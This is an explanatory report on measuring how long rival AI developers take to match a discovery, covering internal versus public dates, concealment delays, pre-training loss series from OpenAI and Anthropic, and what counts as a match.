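# Measuring how long rivals take to match a new AI discovery

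## What a replication lag is and which dates define it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often match a rival's discovery, such as a better way of training models or a model that can do something no earlier model could. The replication lag is the time from a discovery to the first rival match, when another developer first reaches the same method, result or capability. Most of the lags that researchers have measured so far have been months rather than years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, calculated in 2026 that the best downloadable models had trailed the best models available only through their developers' services by an average of four months since January of that year.

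A measured replication lag depends on which dates count as its start and end. Companies work on their models in private before announcing them, so both a discovery and a rival's match have a private date and a public date. Two careful people can therefore report lags for the same events that differ by a factor of two or more.

### How a model comes to exist before outsiders hear of it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model gets good at producing text, images or computer code. Before the main training, developers run experiments to find out which changes to the method or data help. These experiments account for most of AI laboratories' spending on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

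The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build and release a model. They first collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, alternating this with tests until the model does what they want. Finally, they build it into a working system and deploy it, either to customers or only to their own staff. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, calls access limited to the developing organisation "internal deployment".

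A company can stay at the internal stage for as long as it likes. Its reasons may include safety testing and competition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a model that speeds up a company's own research would do the same for any rival that could buy access to it. According to that commentary, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal use before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the usual period at "weeks or months". METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to the practice because laboratories that announce a model only at its release expose the public to risks that nobody outside the laboratory knew about.

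One case has firm dates for both internal use and publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview records that an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. The company published the card six weeks later, on 7 April, and even then gave access only to selected partners working on cyber defence. The February date is a little late as a marker of when the company knew how strong the model was, because signs of unusual strength during training had prompted the review.

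The private period will usually be longer for a method than for the model that results from it. A laboratory that discovers a better training technique in an experiment must still complete the main training run, then post-training and tests, before it has a model to announce. It may also release the model without ever describing the technique.

### Four dates and several lags

Four dates are enough to describe a discovery and its first match:

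- **The leader's first internal use** is the date on which the leading laboratory first had the method or model working for its own staff.
- **The leader's first publication** is the date on which outsiders could first learn of the discovery, through an announcement, a paper or a release.
- **The rival's first internal match** is the date on which another developer first had the same thing working in private.
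- **The rival's first public match** is the date on which outsiders could first learn that the rival had it.

An announcement counts as publication even if nobody outside the company can use the model yet. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's model o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, so this report uses the December date.

Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, and count the months from the day Alder's staff first use a new model.

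| Month | What happens | Which date it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder's staff start using the model | Leader's first internal use |
| 5 | Alder announces it | Leader's first publication |
| 9 | Birch has an equally good model working in private | Rival's first internal match |
| 11 | Birch releases its model | Rival's first public match |

This one history yields four different lags.

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Lag |
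|---|---|---|
| Alder's first internal use | Birch's first internal match | 9 months |
| Alder's first publication | Birch's first public match | 6 months |
| Alder's first publication | Birch's first internal match | 4 months |
| Alder's first internal use | Birch's first public match | 11 months |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Alder had the capability for nine months before Birch did. Birch took four months to match it after learning there was something to match. Alder had its model for eleven months before the public could see that anyone else had one. The six-month lag is the only one an outsider can calculate from announcements alone, so people usually quote that one.

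Mixing up these dates can greatly change the measured lag. Based on the dates in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind's Gopher came seven months after the publication of OpenAI's GPT-3 if we use the development date DeepMind gave, and nineteen months after if we use the date of DeepMind's paper.

### Getting from the public lag to the internal one

The internal-to-internal lag measures how far ahead a laboratory really is. Alder's lead was nine months by this measure, but only six months by the public record. The two figures differ because Alder and Birch had different concealment delays, meaning the time between a developer's first internal use and its first publication. Alder's delay was five months and Birch's was two.

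The relation is simple to derive. Write L₁ and L₂ for the leader's internal and public dates, and R₁ and R₂ for the rival's. The leader's concealment delay is C_L = L₂ − L₁ and the rival's is C_R = R₂ − R₁. Then L₁ = L₂ − C_L and R₁ = R₂ − C_R, so

R₁ − L₁ = (R₂ − C_R) − (L₂ − C_L) = (R₂ − L₂) + C_L − C_R

or in words:

**internal-to-internal lag = public-to-public lag + leader's concealment delay − rival's concealment delay**

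For Alder and Birch this gives 6 + 5 − 2 = 9 months, as it should.

Secrecy therefore distorts the public lag only when the two companies withhold their results for different lengths of time. If both withhold them for a year, the delays cancel. The next table keeps Alder's and Birch's public dates six months apart and changes only what happened in private.

| Leader's concealment delay | Rival's concealment delay | Internal lag | The public lag of 6 months is |
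|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months | 6 months | right |
| 5 months | 2 months | 9 months | 3 months too short |
| 1 month | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months too long |

The public lag is too short when the leader spends a long time testing a model, or keeps it for its own research, while the follower releases as soon as it has something to show. It is too long when the follower takes longer to publish than the leader, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

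If the delays differ enough, the public record can get the order wrong. Suppose Alder keeps its model private for ten months, while Birch has its own working in month 3 and publishes in month 4. The public lag is minus six months, so outsiders believe Birch led. The identity gives −6 + 10 − 1 = 3, so Alder was three months ahead. Barring a leak, Birch cannot have learned anything from Alder, because Birch's model was working seven months before Alder disclosed anything. Rethink Priorities calls this multiple discovery, in which two developers independently arrive at the same idea or result. Because this can happen, a lag does not always measure the time it takes to copy.

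An outsider usually knows at most one of the two delays, but one is enough to bound the internal lag, because a concealment delay cannot be negative. If the outsider knows only that Alder waited five months, the internal lag is at most 6 + 5 = 11 months. If they know only that Birch waited two months, it is at least 6 − 2 = 4 months. For Claude Mythos Preview, counting from 24 February, the internal lag can exceed the public lag by at most six weeks. For a public lag of four months, that is a correction of up to about a third, which is too large to ignore.

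### Matching an idea and matching a capability

"The same thing" needs a definition, because a rival can match a discovery in two senses. The idea lag is the time a rival takes to start using the same method. The capability lag is the time it takes to build a model that does equally well at the same task, whatever method it uses.

Researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. A capability lag is therefore always specific to a test or to a way of combining tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The size of the lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that downloadable models were roughly four to six months behind on tests with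 public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

A company can understand a discovery well before it can reproduce the resulting capability. Epoch AI imagines a company that understood all of a competitor's innovations on the day of release. It would still have to carry out a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. A company with far less computing power might know exactly what to do but not have enough to do it.

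A rival can also gain a capability without using the idea behind it, mainly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a model called R1 that solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and developers then trained smaller models from another family, Qwen2.5, on R1's outputs. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, according to figures Epoch AI collected. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The larger Qwen model came close to R1's score without the trial-and-error training that had taught R1 to reason. It is less clear how well such a score reflects broader ability, since distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

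Distillation also ties the lag to the date when rivals can first use the stronger model. It requires that model's outputs, so a rival normally cannot begin before then, even if the model has already been announced. Rivals cannot distil a model that never leaves the laboratory.

The length of the lag also depends on how strictly one defines a match. Rethink Priorities counts a model as a replication only if its developers trained it from scratch with an identical architecture (the design of the network) and it performs within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. It classes a model that comes from a small change to an existing method, and performs as well or better, as "incremental research". Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Some cutoff is necessary, but a strict one tends to produce longer lags because many rivals don't want to build an exact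 copy when they could build something better.

Many published comparisons set open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, against closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or not at all. When a developer releases open weights, everyone with enough hardware has the capability that same day, and the developer cannot take it back. They may not learn the idea behind it, however, because the training data and the experiments that led to the method cannot be recovered from the weights alone.

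### Who uses these figures

One audience is people deciding how much to spend on protecting research secrets. Strong protection is expensive, and AI Frontiers notes that measures such as cutting a laboratory's networks off from the internet could slow its work. Guarding a method gains the laboratory at most three months if rivals would find it on their own in that time, but the expense is much easier to justify if they would need two years. The decision therefore depends on the idea lag for a method that has stayed secret, which lags measured after a publication probably understate. Even a bare announcement can help rivals. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others put real effort into doing it too.

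The other main use is in planning safety work. A company's lead time is how long it can expect to keep an advantage before a rival matches it, and a company that is ahead could use part of that time to make its models safer without falling behind. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies against misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) partly by how much time each would have. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years, Plan B assumes the US government secures one to three years, and Plan C assumes a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months.

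The relevant lag for Plan C is the internal-to-internal one for capabilities, because a rival's model ends the lead even if it is unreleased. The range is narrow enough that the choice of dates matters a great deal. If Alder had relied on public dates, it would have planned for six months of safety work when it had nine. If the delays had been reversed, it would have planned for six months when it had three.

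## Dating first use inside the laboratory

To work out an internal lag from a public one, an outsider needs to know when each developer's staff first had the model or method working. Companies seldom publish that date. The public often learns the date of a related event instead, such as the end of training or the day an outside tester got access, and these events can be weeks or months apart.

### Recording a range instead of a day

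An internal date is safer to record as an interval, with an earliest and a latest possible day. If staff first used a model between day E and day T, and the company published on day P, the concealment delay is at least P − T and at most P − E.

Several sources on the same event can narrow the interval, which then runs from the latest of their earliest possible dates to the earliest of their latest possible dates. For example, if a company wrote that it finished a model in May and a leaked message shows staff using it on 20 May, the interval for finishing the model shrinks from 1–31 May to 1–20 May. If no day fits all the sources, at least one is wrong or they describe different events.

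The uncertainty in an internal lag is the sum of the uncertainties in its two dates. The shortest possible lag runs from the leader's latest possible date to the rival's earliest, and the longest runs from the leader's earliest to the rival's latest. If each date is uncertain by a month, the lag is uncertain by two months, which is a lot for a lag of about four months.

### Where internal dates come from

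The best evidence is usually the developer's own research paper or system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks), because the developer has the records. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 system card for GPT-4 that the model had finished training in August 2022, and DeepMind's paper on Gopher gave a development date about a year before publication. However, the developer chooses which event to disclose. "Finished training" may refer only to pre-training, and "available to staff" may refer to a date well after a small team started using the model.

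Court records can be just as firm, because witnesses testify under oath and companies must hand over documents from the time. But lawsuits are rarely about when a model first worked. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million pirated books in June 2021. The company first released Claude 21 months later, in March 2023, but the delay between first use and release was surely shorter, because any model trained on those books came after the download.

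Outside evaluators sometimes see models before the public does. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns what METR calls the "July 15th models". These models existed by 15 July, but that was a reporting date, and staff may already have been using them for a day or for months. Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from the review.

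Press leaks tend to use code names, which outsiders then have to match to products. In early December 2025 *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI was working on a model called Garlic. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and many people assumed it was Garlic. Others objected that a model still in post-training on 2 December could hardly have shipped nine days later, and thought GPT-5.2 was more likely an earlier project called Shallotpeat. If they are right, using the Garlic report to date GPT-5.2 gives the wrong internal date, even though the report may well have been accurate.

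Staff recollections are vaguer still. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. "Two years" is a round number, so it suggests only roughly when the research began, and it doesn't indicate when any of the methods first worked.

The weakest evidence is the training-data cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. It gives only the earliest possible date of first use. Most of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021, eleven months before OpenAI finished training the model and eighteen months before its release. Developers also add some newer data late in training, so a model's answers may include events that happened after most of its training text was collected. The cutoff can therefore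 mislead even as a lower bound.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The system card gives only the month in which training ended, August 2022, so the internal date falls between 1 and 31 August and the concealment delay is between 195 and 225 days. A delay near the longer end is more likely, because OpenAI also wrote that it had been preparing the model for launch since early August.

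OpenAI said in its release announcement that it had spent six months making the model safer and better behaved. Counting back from 14 March gives mid-September, which is later than the August interval. The dates probably differ because the six months cover work that began after the model existed.

The August model differed slightly from the one customers got. In the system card, OpenAI compared an early version with the launch version, and they differed largely in how they responded to dangerous requests. The August date is still the better one for measuring a replication lag, because the model already had most of its capability. If anything, the date is slightly late, because engineers can try out a partly trained model before the training run ends.

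### Claude Mythos Preview

The interval for Claude Mythos Preview looks much shorter, at 42 days from staff access on 24 February 2026 to the announcement on 7 April. But staff received an early version, and Anthropic may have kept training it during those six weeks, so the February model may not have been the one it announced. Whether 24 February is the right starting date depends on which event that date is supposed to mark.

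| Event | Earliest | Latest | Delay until 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version first worked for the people training or reviewing it | unknown | 23 February | at least 43 days |
| Staff first had access to an early version | 24 February | 24 February | 42 days |
| Staff first had access to the announced version | 24 February | 7 April | 0 to 42 days |

The 23 February date follows from the 24-hour safety review Anthropic carried out before opening access. The 42-day figure is correct for first internal use as defined here if the early version already had the abilities that made the model notable. If those abilities came from later training, the delay was shorter.

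### What pre-training loss measures

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a new kind of internal record that covers both unreleased and public models. The records use pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before post-training.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and must predict "chocolate". If it gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.2 the loss is 1.61. The loss on a whole text of N tokens is the average:

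loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Lower is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

The test text has to be absent from the training data, or a model could do well by memorising it. OpenAI tests on its own code. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase "a very good held out" because the company knows it is not on the internet.

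### OpenAI's series

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's series on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposes loss as a common measure for developers that want to coordinate limits on AI progress, and acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

The table gives some of the values listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column is a score on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models.

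| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not given |

In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token about 37% on (geometric) average and the unreleased model about 48%.

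The middle rows show that loss misses discoveries made in post-training, which is its main limit as a dating tool. OpenAI's o1, the company's first model trained at length to reason in writing before it answers, scored more than 15 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Someone with only the loss series could not tell that OpenAI had discovered anything between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss series in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), stresses there that loss does not depend on post-training.

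#### The dates on the points

According to Raschka, OpenAI's points carry the date of release or evaluation. Public models apparently get their release dates, and the unreleased model can only have an evaluation date. Neither date marks the end of pre-training, although a developer can measure the loss as soon as pre-training is over. The gap is known for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 but had finished training by the end of August 2022.

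If every model had waited equally long for release, the whole curve would be too late by that amount but its slope would be correct, whereas if the waits changed, the slope is wrong too. The most striking finding from the data depends on that slope. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the series, plotted 13 OpenAI models by release date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

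Suppose the wait between training and release was two months shorter for OpenAI's latest model than for a model it released nine months earlier. The two models would then have finished training eleven months apart, and the recent rate would be 0.128 a year, still almost six times the old rate. Shorter waits alone are therefore unlikely to explain the acceleration, though they could exaggerate it.

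A more serious problem for dating discoveries is that old ideas can reach a released model all at once. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in quick succession. If so, some of the methods behind the 2026 drop could date from 2024. gw treats this as the default explanation rather than established fact, but it fits Brockman's remark, and I see nothing in the loss figures that rules it out.

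Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

#### How far ahead the unreleased model was

Cotra and colleagues sensibly left the unreleased model out of their fit, since it has a different kind of date. The model's loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which amounts to a little over two months of progress at the recent rate of improvement, or sixteen months at the rate before 2026. The two-month figure is much more plausible for late 2026, but it depends entirely on a trend with less than a year of data.

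A given drop in loss also does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. The Epoch index did not accelerate nearly as much as OpenAI's loss did. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use a longer written output, which loss does not capture. METR offered this explanation in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

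### Anthropic's series

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss figures, including three unreleased models. The dates below are those that 机器之心 gives.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | not given |
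| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These dates do not seem to follow one rule. Anthropic publicly introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so its September date makes sense only as an internal date, unless 机器之心 misread the chart. But Mythos Preview is dated April, the month of its announcement, although staff had an early version in February.

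Anthropic may have dated each model by when its final version became available to staff, which would reconcile the two. The announced version of Mythos Preview would then have reached staff in the first week of April, and its delay would be at most six days instead of 42. It is just as possible that the chart mixes internal and public dates. The April point therefore supports keeping the 0-to-42-day interval for the announced version but doesn't justify narrowing it.

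If Fable 5.2's internal date is in September, its concealment delay was 40 to 69 days, depending on the day. That is similar to the 42 days for the early Mythos Preview and far shorter than the delay for GPT-4.

The unreleased models provide a separate check on how long Anthropic had that level of ability in private. The August model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower on the AECI. The September model scored 2.4 points higher than Fable 5.2. If the chart's months are accurate, Anthropic had a model better than Fable 5.2 by 30 September, at least 40 days before Fable 5.2 was released to the public.

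Only a minimum delay can be calculated for the unreleased models so far. By 4 December, Anthropic had held the August model for at least 95 days. This assumes that it is a separate model and not an early version of one the company later released. That assumption may be wrong, because the model's loss is close to Fable 5.2's.

Kaplan confirmed in a caption to the chart that the November model was the strongest in use inside Anthropic when the series came out. An evaluation date alone would not show that staff were using the model. The distinction may soon matter more, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Under such a rule, the date training ended would no longer be a good estimate of the date of first internal use.

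### Timing one company against the other

Comparing the two loss curves directly does not show which lab reached a given level first, because their scales differ. As Mowshowitz points out, loss depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI's figures run from 0.99 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.313 to 0.225, but Anthropic's models are not three times better at prediction.

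A model's loss depends partly on its tokenizer. Suppose the negative logarithms over a file add up to 800. If the tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.80. If longer tokens reduce the count to 900, the loss is 0.89, although the model predicts the file equally well. This may distort even OpenAI's own series, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart does not correct for the change.

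Comparing percentage falls in loss doesn't help either, because some text is inherently harder to predict. Loss fell by 26% over OpenAI's series and by 28% over Anthropic's, but equal percentages on different texts need not mean equal progress. For a valid comparison, both companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and divide the total loss by the text's length in characters instead of tokens. Each company's best test text is probably its own private code, which it has obvious reasons not to share with a competitor.

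Loss could also become less reliable if companies agree to limits based on it. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends a training run, and then make up for it in post-training, at almost no commercial cost. An outsider would then date the underlying progress too late.

The AECI comes closer to a common standard for comparing dates, because Anthropic applied it to both companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November. The chart shows Anthropic's unreleased models passing that score between August and September, two to three months earlier. However, this compares Anthropic's private date with OpenAI's public one, the combination that made Alder's lead look longest. OpenAI's unreleased model has no AECI score. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in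 their public ones, which favours Claude.

### METR's chart of unreleased models

A month before Anthropic published its series, outsiders had seen AECI scores for some of its unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw pre-training metrics, computing figures and benchmark scores for internal models.

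METR plotted the unreleased models by date under neutral labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4". With these models included, METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace.

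Anthropic kept most of the evidence behind the chart secret, including a majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR was able to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their content. The chart therefore shows roughly when Anthropic had models of a certain strength, but outsiders can't use it to date the methods that produced them, which they would need to do to measure an idea lag.

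The neutral labels also leave readers guessing about the models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) notes that "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" have the same dates as public models, and thinks they are different versions of the same pre-trained models. If so, their dates may refer to the shared model rather than to when staff first used that version.

These pairs give a rough idea of how much an early version's score can differ from a later one's. The gaps are 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converts to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If the February version of Mythos Preview trailed the announced one by a similar amount, the gap would equal about half of the model's 42-day delay.

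## Dating the publication and the first match by a rival

Public dates are easier to find than internal ones, but most discoveries have several. A company may announce a model, let a few outsiders try it, describe it in a paper, sell access to it and release its weights, all on different days. Dating a rival's match means choosing among the same kinds of dates and also deciding what counts as a match.

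### Choosing a publication date

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the choice of date changes any lag involving o3 by 117 days. That is almost as long as the four-month gap Epoch AI reports between open-weight and closed models.

Some outsiders got access to o3 between its announcement and its official release. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), safety researchers could apply to test forthcoming models from the day of the announcement. The deadline was 10 January, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*. On 2 February, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT feature that researches a question on the web and writes a report, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Tool to Conduct ‘Deep Research’ Online* reported. The feature ran on a version of o3, so some subscribers were reading o3's output ten weeks before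 the official release. In that release, on 16 April, OpenAI gave o3 to developers and most paying ChatGPT users, but Enterprise and Edu customers got it a week later (OpenAI, 2025).

Which of these dates to use depends on the question.

| Question | Start the clock at | Date for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| How long did rivals take once they knew it was possible? | The first announcement backed by evidence | 20 December 2024 |
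| How long did they take once they could collect the model's answers? | The first access for ordinary users | 2 February 2025 |
| How long did they take once they could read how it worked? | The first paper or code that explains the method | None by the April release |
| How long did customers have only one supplier? | General access | 16 April 2025 |
| How long did it take until anyone could run such a model on their own hardware? | The first release of weights by any developer | Not an o3 date, since OpenAI offered o3 only as a service |

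If nobody has specified a question, the date of the announcement is the best default. The announcement should come with evidence, since a company can say it is working on something long before it succeeds. OpenAI's o3 announcement qualifies because ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, had tested the model and presented the scores at the event.

A public-to-public lag should start and end with the same kind of event. Measuring from one company's announcement to a rival's general release adds the time the rival spent preparing its launch to the lag.

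Developers sometimes release a model before announcing it. Epoch AI dates the publication of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to 2 February 2026, but Moonshot released the weights on 27 January. The first publication date is 27 January, because anyone could download and test the model from then on.

### Keeping the date and the model together

OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had announced. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the announced version's December results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. It scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI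 confirmed that the released model was different and that customers would get less computing per question than the December version had used.

A rival that scored 60% in May 2025 would have beaten the version of o3 that people could use, but not the version OpenAI had announced. Whether the lag is measured from the announcement or the release, the score to beat has to come from the version that existed on that date.

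When using a database, it is easy to mistakenly pair the publication date of one version of a model with the score of another. Epoch AI's table lists o3 with its December 2024 publication date, but its score of 147.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on the April 2025 version. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, scored 147.4. Counting from December, Grok 4 took 201 days to match o3, but the December version isn't the one that was scored. Counting from April gives 84 days, which is the better figure because it compares two models that people could use.

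Databases also differ in what they mean by a date. Epoch AI's documentation says that "publication date" can refer to publication, announcement or release. When Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and when it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. The first rule can make a date wrong by up to 16 days. The second can make it wrong by up to six months, which is longer than many of the lags people want to measure. Epoch AI's table lists 15 March 2023 for the model Falcon-40B, ten weeks before its release. That could be the exact day or a placeholder for some time in March, so it needs checking against the original source.

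### Documents that fix a date

Researchers often look for a date-stamped document, but some stamps show when a result became public and others show only that it existed in private.

| Stamp | What it establishes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First version of a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) | Outsiders could read that version | The result may appear only in a later version |
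| Conference submission deadline | The authors had a draft in private | They may have added the result during review |
| Patent priority date, usually the day of the first application | Someone had written the idea down in private | The application need not show that the method worked |
| Code commit, a saved change in a software project | Someone probably had the code by then | The programmer can alter the date, and the project may have been private |
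| Archived copy of a web page | The page was public by then | It may have gone up earlier |

Private timestamps help to date first internal use, but they are not publication dates. Patent offices normally keep an application secret until eighteen months after its priority date, so using the priority date as the publication date would start the measured interval up to eighteen months too early.

Preprints need checking version by version. DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1 in a preprint in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the September version revealed for the first time that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model. A lag for the method should start in January, but September is the better date for measuring how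 quickly rivals responded to learning how cheap the training was.

### What counts as a match

A rival can match a discovery by using the same method, obtaining the same result or reaching the same score, and a different company could be first by each standard. With R1, for example, DeepSeek's method was to reward the model for correct answers instead of teaching it to copy worked examples that people had chosen. A rival matches the method when it trains a model this way. It matches the result when this training makes its own model reason much better, even if that model is small and weak. It matches the score when one of its models does as well as R1 on a given test, however the rival trained it.

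#### An equal score from a different method

Scores are the easiest standard to apply from outside, but they are little evidence of which method a rival used, as the Qwen models distilled from R1 showed. To show that a rival has the method, an outsider needs the code or a description of the training. Ideally, the rival has also tested its model without the method and found that the score falls.

Whether a rival has matched a model's score also depends on the test. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison. Someone could therefore argue either that DeepSeek had caught up or that it hadn't by choosing which benchmarks to cite. The only good protection against this is to choose the test before looking at the scores.

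The date of the first match also depends on how close a rival's score must be. Google's June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.7 on the ECI, just below o3's 147.3, and each score is uncertain by several points. If a score that close counts as a match, a rival matched the released o3 within 62 days instead of 84. Similarly, Epoch AI's average gap of four months becomes six months if the follower's score must be strictly higher.

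#### A partial reproduction

A rival may get a method to work in a small model and never try it at full size. The rival has then matched the method, and perhaps the result, but not the score.

A claimed match should cover the whole test and count unanswered questions as failures, because a score on part of the test can be mistaken for a match. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 on its high reasoning setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which looks close to the 87.5% from December. But ARC Prize found that earlier answers were more often correct, so the 37 puzzles were probably easier than the rest, and it kept the result off its leaderboard. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%.

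#### Tuning to the benchmark

Training on a test's public questions can raise a model's score without making it much better at anything else. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the December o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. ARC Prize scored the model on puzzles outside the public set, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, but training on similar puzzles probably helped. A rival whose model lacked that training would look further behind than it was.

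Tuning by the follower makes the lag look too short. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models lag further on private tests than on public ones. The best check is a private test, or questions written after both companies finished training.

#### A rival that never tried

A discovery may remain unmatched because no rival wanted to match it. Job advertisements, patents, staff accounts and reports of failed attempts can show whether a company was trying, but companies seldom publicise their failures.

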